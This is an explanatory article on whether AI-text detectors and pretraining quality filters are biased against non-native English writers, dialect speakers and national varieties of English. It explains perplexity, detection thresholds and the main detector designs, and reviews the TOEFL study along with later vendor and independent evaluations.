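# Bias against non-native English in AI detectors and pretraining quality filters

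## What do AI detectors and quality filters do, and when is one of them biased?

AI-text detectors and pretraining quality filters both assess a text by its form. A detector estimates the probability that a language model wrote the text. A quality filter keeps or drops web pages before a developer trains a language model on them. Researchers have claimed that both are biased against people whose English differs from the edited prose of American and British publishing. They say detectors mistake learners' plain English for machine output, while filters discard dialect, mixed-language pages and English from countries such as India and Nigeria. The two claims rest on different evidence and involve mechanisms that are opposite in one respect.

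A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a model that, after the phrase "So long and thanks for", assigns *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33. To generate text, the software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and predicts again. Models actually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most English tokens correspond roughly to words.

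Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building such a model. The developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and reason through problems. Open models get most of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put the archive at about 250 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month.

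An AI-text detector gives a piece of writing a score, usually with a label such as "human" or "AI". Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families. The simplest detectors compute statistics from the probabilities that a language model gives to each token, on the theory that machine text is more predictable than human text. "Zero-shot" detectors use these probabilities in more sophisticated ways, for instance by comparing those from two different models. Classifiers learn from large collections of texts labeled "human" or "AI". None of these detectors can point to evidence, as a plagiarism checker can point to a copied passage, so nobody can cross-check the result, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out.

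Still, 68% of teachers in a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation, said they used AI detectors (Youth Today, 2024). Editors use them to screen out machine-written submissions, and Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say editors falsely accused them.

Model developers use quality filters to screen web pages in bulk, because much of the raw web consists of boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech, and training on it costs money. Albalak and colleagues divide any filter into a function that gives each page a number and a mechanism that keeps or drops the page based on that number. The function can be as crude as a word count. One common rule drops every document of fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words. The function can also be a model that scores how closely a page resembles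 a reference corpus, a body of text, such as Wikipedia, that the developer has chosen as an example of good writing. Before any of this, developers usually run language identification, which labels the language of each page so that they can keep only the English ones.

### Perplexity

Some detectors and some filters rest on the same measurement. The perplexity of a text is a measure of how poorly a given language model predicts it. If the text has N tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, each in the light of the tokens before it, then

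perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

The formula takes the logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. Dividing by N lets us compare short texts with long ones.

Take two four-word sentences, with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Sum of the logs | Mean | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
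| She went to school | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.08 | −9.21 | −2.303 | 10 |
| She waltzed to school | 0.05, 0.0001, 0.2, 0.01 | −18.42 | −4.605 | 100 |

The four logarithms for the plain sentence are −2.996, −2.996, −0.693 and −2.526. Their sum is about −9.21 and their average is −2.303, so the perplexity is exp(2.303), or 10. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. The odd verb *waltzed* raises the perplexity to 100, both because it is improbable and because it makes the words after it harder to predict.

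Perplexity depends on the model as well as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin show this with the string "red red red red blue". Its perplexity is 3 under a model that gives each of three colours the same probability, but 1.89 under a model that gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. So when someone reports that a learner's essay has low perplexity, or that a dialect page has high perplexity, readers need to know which model they used and what text it was trained on.

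Detectors and filters also read the number in opposite directions. For a perplexity-based detector, low perplexity is a sign of a machine. For a perplexity-based filter it is a sign of quality. CCNet, a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, uses a small model trained on Wikipedia to compute the perplexity of each paragraph; as Albalak and colleagues explain, a low value counts as close to Wikipedia and a high one as poor quality. A writer who sticks to common words in common orders therefore runs a risk with the detector, and a writer whose grammar or spelling is rare on Wikipedia runs a risk with the filter. (The two tools use different models, so an unlucky text could fail both.)

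### Thresholds and error rates

A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score at which a detector flags a text or a filter drops a page.

Suppose a teacher runs twenty essays through a detector that scores them from 0 to 100. The ten written by students score 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 80. The ten written by a language model score 40, 50, 60, 70, 75, 85, 90, 92, 95 and 98.

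| Flag at or above | Student essays wrongly flagged | Machine essays missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 70 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 90 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The middle column is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI-written. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but the detector then misses more AI-written essays. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of human and AI essays overlap.

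Suppose that the five students with the highest scores learned English as a second language and the other five grew up with it. At a threshold of 50, the overall false positive rate is 30%, but it is 60% for the learners and zero for the others. At 70, the rates are 20% and zero. At 90, both are zero, although the learners' essays still score higher and the teacher misses most of the cheating. A vendor's overall false positive rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any one group, particularly if that group makes up a small part of the test set. Two groups can also have equal flag rates at a high threshold even when one group's scores are much higher.

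The false positive rate is also easy to mistake for the chance that a flagged writer is innocent, which depends on how many of the essays are machine-written. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human essays and 90% of machine-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 90 of those and 9 human ones, so about one in eleven flagged essays is human. If only 10 are machine-written, it flags 9 of those and about 10 human ones, so about half the flagged essays are human. People also often read the score for a single essay as the detector's degree of certainty, which *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* calls potentially misleading.

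To measure a false positive rate, researchers need texts known to be written by humans. Park and colleagues used academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, so any flag could be counted as an error. (The manuscripts came from customers of Wordvice, an editing firm that employs one of the three researchers.) They ran 13 public detectors on the manuscripts with no special tuning. One detector, Binoculars, flagged 0.0% of the unedited manuscripts. MAGE flagged 16.7%, a classifier based on the model RoBERTa flagged 93.1%, and a simple method called Log-rank flagged all of them. A false positive rate therefore applies only to one detector, at one threshold, on one set of texts.

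For filters, the corresponding figure is the removal rate, the share of a group's pages that a filter drops, which also depends on the threshold. Albalak and colleagues report that C4, an English web corpus, includes only pages that a language identifier gave at least a 0.99 probability of being English. The cutoff was 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Dolma, and even Dolma's removed 61.7% of web pages. C4 used a different identifier from the other two, so its cutoff is not strictly comparable with theirs. Raising the cutoff keeps out more text in other languages but tends to remove more English dialect too. Quality classifiers involve the same choice between strict and loose cutoffs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) scored each page from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and tested dropping everything above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7.

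Unlike a false positive rate, a removal rate counts every page that a filter drops, including those that anyone would want to drop, so it is not an error rate on its own.

### Four groups of writers

Discussions of this subject often conflate four groups of people who have little in common except that they don't write in the style of *The New York Times*.

Non-native writers, who learned English after another first language, range from beginners to professors. Linguists have found that their prose has, on average, a smaller range of words, simpler sentences and more repetition, which are also traits of much machine text. The best-known evidence about detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which found that seven detectors flagged as machine-written an average of 61% of essays for the TOEFL, a test of English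 for foreign students, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders.

Speakers of non-standard dialects are mostly native speakers. African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use, has its own rules. Jurafsky and Martin (who call it African American English) give the example of *finna*, an auxiliary verb that marks the immediate future, as in "my phone finna die". The main evidence on these dialects concerns filters. *Data Caricatures* (2025), for instance, studies African American Language in pretraining corpora and covers 16 filters.

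Indian English and Nigerian English are established national varieties, with their own newspapers, schoolbooks and educated usage. Many of the people who write them have used English since early childhood alongside another language, so the line between native and "non-native" is blurred, and some would reject the "non-native" label. Nigerian Pidgin is a separate, English-based language whose vocabulary and word patterns differ markedly from those of American English. Studies of national varieties usually have to rely on location. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) assigns millions of websites to the country that each site's "about" page mentions most often, and estimates that this gives the right country for 91% of sites. This is good evidence of where a site comes from but weaker evidence of whose English is on it, since a site from India might be the work of a Delhi novelist,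 a British expatriate or an advertising agency.

A filter that drops a Turkish page from an English corpus has worked correctly, so people writing in other languages are in a different position from non-native writers of English. Whether developers should build English-only corpora is a fair question, but it is separate from whether a filter made an error. Pages in two languages are harder to judge. Lucy and colleagues found that filters can remove English from regions where it is not the main language, because they treat each page as having only one language.

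One person can belong to several of these groups, but evidence about one group does not carry over to another. Detectors may flag learners' essays for being too predictable, whereas text full of *finna* and phonetic spellings is probably hard to predict for a model trained on edited prose. Based on perplexity alone, one would guess that a detector would pass such text and a Wikipedia-based filter would drop it. Actual detectors also use other signals, so this remains a guess until someone tests it on that group's writing.

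### When an unequal result is a bias

A tool is biased against a group if it makes more errors on that group's texts than on other people's texts that are equal in what the tool is supposed to judge.

The definition is easy to apply to detectors. They judge whether a human or a machine wrote a text, so the right answer is the same for every human-written text. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of learners' texts and 2% of native speakers' texts, it is biased against learners, whatever the cause. A high error rate alone doesn't show bias. Log-rank flagged every manuscript in the test by Park and colleagues, but if it also flags every native speaker's manuscript, it is useless but not biased.

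Finding the cause takes more work because groups of writers differ in topic, field, purpose and age as well as first language, and any of these might affect the score. American eighth-graders and TOEFL candidates, for example, were doing different tasks. Park and colleagues raise this objection to group comparisons in general. They instead compare each manuscript with a professionally edited version of itself, which keeps the author and content fixed while the style changes. This design can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers, however, because it includes only non-native authors. Anyone trying to repair a detector needs to know which feature of an essay set it off, though a student facing an accusation may not care.

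Bias is harder to establish in filters than in detectors. Language identification can at least be checked for mistakes, since a page in African American Language is in English and a filter that drops it as foreign is wrong. "Quality" has no correct answer to check against. Albalak and colleagues write that "high-quality" is not a well-defined term for pretraining data, and use it to mean text that humans wrote and probably edited. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* notes that a good Reddit post looks nothing like a good academic paper, and that even peer reviewers disagree a good deal about papers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) compared the scores of the filter behind GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with three outside standards: the factual reliability of news sources, standardised test results and literary prizes. The scores matched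 none of them.

Developers can instead call a page good if training on pages like it produces a better model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that the makers of the DCLM corpus chose their classifier because the resulting models scored higher on general tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Developers can check this standard, but it depends on what the test covers. If no question depends on knowing Nigerian English, the scores won't reflect its loss.

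An unequal removal rate is only the start of an argument that a filter is biased. Lucy and colleagues found that one common set of rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. When they read a sample from the heavily filtered topics, they found that the pages with low scores for English listed product names and specifications. The gap could therefore reflect a bias against fashion or a reasonable exclusion of catalogue pages. A critic who calls it bias has to say in what respect the legal and fashion pages are equal, whether in accuracy, care in the writing or usefulness to a reader, and then show that the filter still treats them differently. Gururangan and colleagues doubt that any such choice can be neutral. They argue that every corpus reflects somebody's idea of good language, and that developers should say whose it is and why it suits the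 purpose.

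## Why did the first AI detectors flag essays by learners of English?

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring teachers had several tools meant to recognise its prose. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in March 2023 and found that they flagged most of the TOEFL essays but very few of the essays by American students. The usual explanation is that learners write predictable English, which detectors mistake for a machine's. This is probably a large part of the answer, but it fits some detectors better than others, because plain English affects the score differently in each of the three families of detectors.

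### Token statistics

The simplest detectors in this family flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Others use ranks. At each point in a text, a language model can list every possible next word from the most to the least likely. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, presented a tool that looks up where the writer's actual word falls on this list. It colours the word green if it is in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. An automatic detector can average the ranks, or use their logarithms, as *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) explains. With logarithms, the step from rank 1 to rank 10 counts as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. Here are some invented values for the word after "Pollution is a serious":

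| Next word | Probability | Rank | Log of rank | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| problem | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | green |
| concern | 0.05 | 4 | 1.39 | green |
| nuisance | 0.001 | 60 | 4.09 | yellow |
| blight | 0.00005 | 900 | 6.80 | red |

A learner who knows *problem* but not *blight* will write *problem*. The words in an essay full of such choices rank near the top of the model's list of likely next words, which the detector treats as a sign of machine writing. Short sentences in a standard order probably have a similar effect, because fewer words could plausibly come next.

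Entropy, the third common statistic, measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible next words, regardless of which one the writer chose. The formula is −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every word w that could come next. Suppose that after "on the other" a model gives *hand* a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.56. If the model gave a hundred words equal probability, the entropy would be 4.61. Learners who rely on stock phrases produce text with low entropy at many points, and a detector can also treat that as a sign of AI writing.

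All these statistics rest on the assumption that text generators draw mostly from the top of the model's list. Gehrmann and colleagues reasoned that generators must do this because their output would otherwise lose its fluency. For a detector to work, people must also do this less than machines do. The researchers checked that with 50 texts from each of three human sources: *The New York Times*, a collection of children's books, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. The human texts used words outside the model's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts did. But journalists, children's authors and scientists in leading journals don't represent the students whose work a teacher reads, and the test included no essays by learners of English.

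Even on this material, average probability was a fairly weak signal. When Gehrmann and colleagues used it to sort the texts, it scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A method based on the four colour bands scored 0.87. They had built the tool to help human readers judge a text, and in a small trial it raised students' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

### Comparing probabilities

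Raw perplexity has another weakness, unrelated to learners, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because a detector that doesn't see the request assigns a low probability to such an unusual combination. Zero-shot detectors try to correct for this by comparing a text's probability with a baseline.

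*DetectGPT* (2023) takes its baseline from altered copies of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which describes a quicker successor, breaks the procedure into three steps. A small model first makes many slightly reworded versions of the passage. A language model then computes the log probability of the original and of each rewrite. Finally the detector compares them:

score = log p(original) − average of log p(rewrite)

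A model-generated passage tends to be at a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely. The score is the passage's log probability minus the average log probability of its rewrites. If the original is at −200 and the rewrites average −215, the score is 15, which suggests that a machine wrote it. A human passage at −260 whose rewrites average −262 scores only 2.

A learner's English could in principle move this score either way. If the writer always picks the most obvious word, most rewrites would be less likely than the original, as they are for machine text, which raises the score. Grammatical mistakes would lower it, because some rewrites would happen to correct them and become more likely.

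Binoculars, a detector built by Hans and colleagues, uses a second language model to set its baseline. It divides the log of the text's perplexity by the log of its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions for the next word are according to the other model, across the whole text. Cross-perplexity shows how hard the passage is to continue, regardless of which words the writer chose next. The detector flags text that scores below about 0.9.

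A detector that uses perplexity alone cannot distinguish between two texts that both have a log-perplexity of 2.0 (a perplexity of about 7.4). If the log cross-perplexity is 2.5 for the first text and 2.0 for the second, their Binoculars scores are 0.8 and 1.0. Binoculars flags only the first, because it was more predictable than its context required. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well inside the machine range.

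The baseline should give learners some protection. A simple essay on a familiar topic is easy to continue, so the cross-perplexity falls along with the perplexity. Hans and colleagues found very few errors on essays from a forum for learners. But the protection is incomplete, because a writer who keeps choosing the most likely word lowers the perplexity more than the cross-perplexity. Text that the model has practically memorised is also at risk of being flagged. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, and it classified three of eleven famous texts as machine-written.

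### Trained classifiers

A classifier, such as OpenAI's 2019 detector for its GPT-2 model, learns from texts labelled as human or machine-written. Its developers don't specify which features to use, so it may use any that happened to separate the two groups.

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a classifier on Czech, and it correctly identified 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren as human-written. These essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. When they replaced them with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42.4%. The character appeared nowhere in the training data, and they suspect that the classifier had learned to treat rare tokens in general as a sign of human writing.

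Such a rule would hurt anyone with a small vocabulary, even though the classifier never computes perplexity. Park and colleagues point out more generally that features of learners' writing can become cues by accident during training. This would happen if, say, the human examples were all polished professional prose and the machine examples were plainer.

Classifiers also make mistakes on types of writing that differ from their training data. Al Ali and colleagues trained a very simple classifier, based on word counts, mostly on news and magazines. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts from the same collection, but 80% of abstracts from university theses written before ChatGPT. A classifier might therefore misjudge an exam essay because of its genre, whatever the writer's first language.

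Al Ali and colleagues point out that two features of learners' English have opposite effects on perplexity. A limited vocabulary lowers it, while mistakes raise it because models assign low probabilities to misspelt words. Park and colleagues' comparison of manuscripts before and after professional editing fits this account. The editors corrected a great deal of grammar and phrasing but barely changed the variety of the vocabulary. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, all four token-statistics detectors gave the edited versions slightly higher AI scores, presumably because the corrected text was easier to predict. Two of the three classifiers shifted in the opposite direction. One of them, MAGE, flagged 16.7% of these manuscripts before editing and 7.6% afterwards.

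### The test on TOEFL essays

Liang and colleagues tested seven publicly available online detectors: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. They describe the methods as a mix of perplexity-based tools and trained classifiers, most of them built on GPT-2. They did not test DetectGPT, which needed too much computing power for wide use, and Binoculars did not yet exist. The study therefore provides little evidence about zero-shot comparison methods.

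Liang and colleagues took the learners' 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. All dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, from a collection the Hewlett Foundation had released for an automated marking competition.

On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the 91 TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays (about 20%), and at least one flagged 89 of them. Hans and colleagues note that individual detectors flagged between 48% and 76% of the TOEFL essays, so none did well on them.

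These numbers come from the April 2023 preprint. The version published in the journal *Patterns* that July gives 61.3% and 5.1%, a difference too small to matter. The preprint is also inconsistent about which model edited some of the essays in a later experiment, naming ChatGPT in the results and methods sections and GPT-4 in the discussion.

To find out why the detectors failed, Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the TOEFL essays with GPT-2 XL, a model whose weights are public. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. The exact p-value deserves some caution, because the methods section describes the test as a paired t-test, which suits two versions of the same essay but not two separate groups. James Zou, the senior member of the team, said in Stanford HAI's *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023)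 that perplexity "correlates with the sophistication of the writing". This description is loose, since bad spelling also raises perplexity.

Al Ali and colleagues later measured both sets of essays with a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B. The average log-perplexity was 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones (perplexities of about 12 and 20), with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.44. If the values follow a bell curve, a random TOEFL essay would be more predictable than a random American one about four times in five. The groups overlapped enough that a detector that used only perplexity would have had to flag more than 5% of the American essays to flag 61% of the TOEFL ones, unless its own model separated the two groups better than Llama does.

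### Changing the words

Comparing the two groups of essays could not show which feature set off the detectors, so Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the word choices in both. It rewrote the TOEFL essays with the instruction "Enhance the word choices to sound more like that of a native speaker," and simplified the word choices in the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them.

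| Essays | Average share flagged | Perplexity after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOEFL, original | 61.22% | |
| TOEFL, with richer words | 11.77% | higher |
| American, original | 5.19% | |
| American, with simpler words | 56.65% | lower |

The two sets of essays practically changed places. After the rewriting, all seven detectors agreed on only one TOEFL essay instead of 18.

The experiment has an awkward side for the detectors. The original TOEFL essays were human work, and the detectors mostly called them machine-written. The enriched essays contained ChatGPT's words, and the detectors mostly called them human. They were five times as likely to flag an essay before a machine had touched it as afterwards. Whether a school would count a ChatGPT-polished essay as cheating depends on its rules, but a tool that is supposed to find machine writing should not become less suspicious when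 a machine adds some. (Liang and colleagues found that similar instructions also helped fully machine-written texts to escape detection.)

Liang and colleagues count the 56.65% for the American essays as misclassification, but ChatGPT had edited these essays, so a detector that flagged one was arguably half right. ChatGPT's involvement cannot be the whole explanation for the flags, though, because it also edited the TOEFL essays and fewer of those were flagged afterwards. Its edits had opposite effects under opposite instructions, which is good evidence that the style of the wording affected the scores.

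The experiment is weaker evidence that vocabulary alone did so. A model told to make an essay sound native may also fix the grammar, vary the sentences and add phrases of its own. A cleaner experiment would have included one version that ChatGPT rewrote without making the language richer or simpler, and another in which people replaced individual words by hand.

The detectors might also have reacted directly to common words rather than to low perplexity. Common words lower an essay's perplexity, so flags and low perplexity would occur together even if a classifier never used perplexity. This is quite likely for at least one of the seven tools, since OpenAI's is a trained classifier. The distinction makes no difference to a student, but a developer could not repair such a detector by removing a perplexity score, because the detector doesn't use one.

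### Objections to the study

Turnitin, which sells a detector that Liang and colleagues did not test, objected that their study used only 91 practice essays, all under 150 words. Turnitin's detector requires at least 300 words because the company found more false positives in shorter texts. Above that minimum, it reported no significant gap between native and non-native writers.

Length does affect these tools, although Turnitin has a commercial interest in the matter. A perplexity score is an average over tokens, and the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a 150-word essay gives a score about 1.4 times as noisy as a 300-word one. The first words of a text are also hard to score because the model has little context for them. For this reason, Al Ali and colleagues leave out the first 50 tokens, which would be a large part of a 150-word essay.

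Noise alone would not single out learners, however, because it spreads scores in both directions and should have affected the American essays too, unless they were much longer. The preprint gives no lengths for either set, so they may have been. But when ChatGPT enriched the wording of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%, so short texts can pass, unless ChatGPT also made the essays much longer. Still, most coursework is longer than 150 words, so the 61% figure can't be assumed to apply to term papers.

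The sample's narrowness is a more serious problem than its small size. With 91 essays, the margin of error on one detector's rate is about ten percentage points either way, well below the 56-point gap between the two groups. But every learner's essay came from one forum, for one exam, in one country. People preparing for the TOEFL may practise set openings and transitions that a language model would find easy to predict, so exam preparation may explain part of the effect. Essays by Brazilian or Nigerian students, or by Chinese students writing about their own research, could give quite different results.

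The comparison group is the study's weakest part. The American eighth-graders were younger than most TOEFL candidates and answered different questions. Thirteen-year-olds misspell words and wander off the point, which makes their essays harder to predict and so less likely to be flagged by a perplexity-based detector. Al Ali and colleagues' Czech data suggest how much age might matter. Among native speakers of Czech, essays by schoolchildren had an average log-perplexity of 3.19, and a small set by 16- to 18-year-olds had 2.85. The difference, 0.34, is about two-thirds of the gap between the TOEFL and American essays, though the numbers do not transfer directly because the languages differ. American university students would have been a much better comparison, and detectors might well have flagged their essays more often than the eighth-graders'.

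The preprint's discussion section contains a hint to the contrary, a mention of a near-zero error rate on "college essays". Liang and colleagues had collected 70 real college admission essays, mostly from an advice site's examples of successful ones. But the results section gives no figure for them, and successful admission essays tend to be lively.

Liang and colleagues also compared adults doing the same task, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by researchers based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than those from English-speaking countries (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after controlling for reviewers' ratings. This partly answers the objection about age and task, but the support is modest. Liang and colleagues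 do not give the size of the difference in the preprint, and they report no detector results for these abstracts. A researcher's country is also a poor guide to first language, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere.

Finally, companies have since updated or replaced detectors like the seven that Liang and colleagues accessed on 15 March 2023. OpenAI withdrew another detector of its own that July because of its low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*. GPTZero now reports no false positives on the same 91 TOEFL essays, although they have been public since 2023 and any developer could have tuned a detector to pass them. When Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, it still flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something other than predictability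 must explain the gap, but nobody has identified it.

Despite these objections, the detectors were biased against this group of writers, whether the cause was first language, exam technique or length. In March 2023, seven popular detectors flagged most of these learners' essays as machine-written, although people had written all of them, and made that mistake far less often with the American essays. Teachers who used these tools on short essays by foreign students would have accused many innocent people. The experiment with the rewritten essays is also good evidence that plain wording contributed to the errors.

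The journal version went further, concluding that the design of many detectors "inherently discriminates against non-native authors", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The evidence does not support "inherently". A detector can use a baseline that allows for simple text, a developer can train a classifier on learners' essays, and the predictability of learners' writing depends on the learner and the language. Al Ali and colleagues found that learners' essays in Czech, which has more complicated word endings than English, had higher perplexity than essays by native-speaking schoolchildren, probably because the learners made so many mistakes.

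## Do current detectors still misjudge non-native writers?

It depends on the detector. The best commercial ones now wrongly flag very few learners' essays, according to tests mostly from the companies that sell them. Several free detectors still flag learners more often than native speakers, and some flag so much human writing of every kind that nobody should use them to accuse anyone of using AI.

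### Tests by exam and detector companies

ETS runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. It doesn't sell detectors, but it has a stake in showing that it can catch cheats fairly. Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, describes training detectors that recognised GRE essays written by ChatGPT with close to 100% accuracy, then comparing their performance on native and non-native writers. Emi (2025) reports in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* that the detectors showed no bias against the non-native writers, based on a sample of around 2,000 non-native essays. The detectors were simple models that used hand-picked features, including perplexity, so a detector can apparently use perplexity without penalising non-native writers.

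Emi, who works for the detector company Pangram, also calls the experiment "highly simplified and contrived". Pangram is a competitor, but the criticism is reasonable because ETS built its detectors for a single exam, whereas a university's detector has to handle lab reports, personal statements and essays on any subject.

Turnitin, which sells its detector to schools and universities, tested it on short texts (150 to 300 words) and longer texts by native and non-native writers, with up to 2,000 texts in each of the four groups. According to Emi, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of the longer non-native texts and 1.3% of the longer native ones. The gap was wider for short texts, and the error rate was significantly above Turnitin's target of 1%.

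Turnitin says the small gap in longer texts is not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean the rates are equal. With 2,000 texts in each group, chance could move the difference by about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out true rates of 2% for learners and 1.3% for native speakers. Most of the learners' texts were short persuasive or informative exercises, because Turnitin had no comparable public collection of full-length university work by both groups.

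Pangram's figures are much lower. Emi ran its detector on four collections of learners' English that the company had kept out of its training data:

| Collection | Texts | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELLIPSE (school pupils) | 3,907 | 0 |
| ICNALE (mostly students in Asia) | 5,600 | 1 |
| PELIC (learners at the University of Pittsburgh) | 15,423 | 7 |
| The 91 TOEFL essays | 91 | 0 |

That makes 8 errors in 25,021 texts, or 0.032%. Emi says this is "not significantly higher" than Pangram's general false positive rate of 0.01%, but it is about three times as high. A rate of 0.01% would produce two or three errors on average in this many texts, and eight or more by chance less than 1% of the time. So Pangram may well misjudge learners more often than other writers. The difference would matter little to an individual student, since the risk is about one in 3,000 per text.

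However, the detector's seller chose the collections, and a detector that rarely flags anything can easily have a low false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) provide independent evidence on the second point in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The two University of Chicago researchers, who declare no conflicts of interest, compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.AI and a free RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four language models. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. When the researchers capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught AI text well. The RoBERTa classifier wrongly flagged roughly 30% to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from the university's Becker Friedman Institute.

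Jabarian and Imas did not test non-native writers as a group, however. Just over half of their human passages were excerpts from novels published before 2000, and the rest were news articles, blogs, reviews and résumés. None were student essays. Some of the reviewers and job applicants probably learned English as a second language, but the data doesn't identify them. The comparison supports Pangram's general claim to accuracy, but Pangram's figures for learners still come from its own tests.

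### Benchmarks by first language, proficiency and dialect

Newer benchmarks compare groups of students more directly. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on student essays, using data on each student's race, gender, family income and status as an English learner. They work at Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fraud and synthetic voices. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, the detectors labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often.

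Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, found gaps in the same direction with four free detectors. They compared 3,996 essays by English learners with 4,000 by other pupils, all from the same collection of persuasive school essays, which is a fairer comparison than one between TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders. They also tested messages in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), African American Language and standard American English. Their employer, Superhuman, owns Grammarly, a writing assistant with its own AI detector.

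The results are hard to interpret, because Basu and colleagues report "recall" without a clear definition. They say that low recall means mistaking human text for AI text, so recall is presumably the share of human texts that the detector recognised as human. On that reading, the detectors wrongly flagged these percentages:

| Detector | English learners | Other pupils | Singlish | African American Language | Standard American |
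| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desklib | 23 | 15 | 74 | 80 | 65 |
| E5-small | 80 | 76 | 65 | 29 | 3 |
| RADAR | 37 | 35 | 75 | 48 | 28 |
| ZipPy | 83 | 77 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

(The precision figures don't fit this reading. On a test set with only human texts, every text that a detector labels human is human, so precision should always be 1, and it isn't. The numbers are therefore tentative.)

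If this reading is right, all four detectors flagged learners' writing more often, by 2 to 8 points. The gaps between dialect and standard English are mostly larger, but those messages come from different collections and probably also differ in topic and length. ZipPy, the only one of the four that relies on something like perplexity, measures how easily a text can be compressed. It flagged most of the essays but hardly any of the messages, whatever their dialect. The other three are trained classifiers, and they flagged dialect more often than standard English. The guess that detectors would pass dialect because it is hard to predict may therefore hold for detectors like ZipPy but not for trained classifiers.

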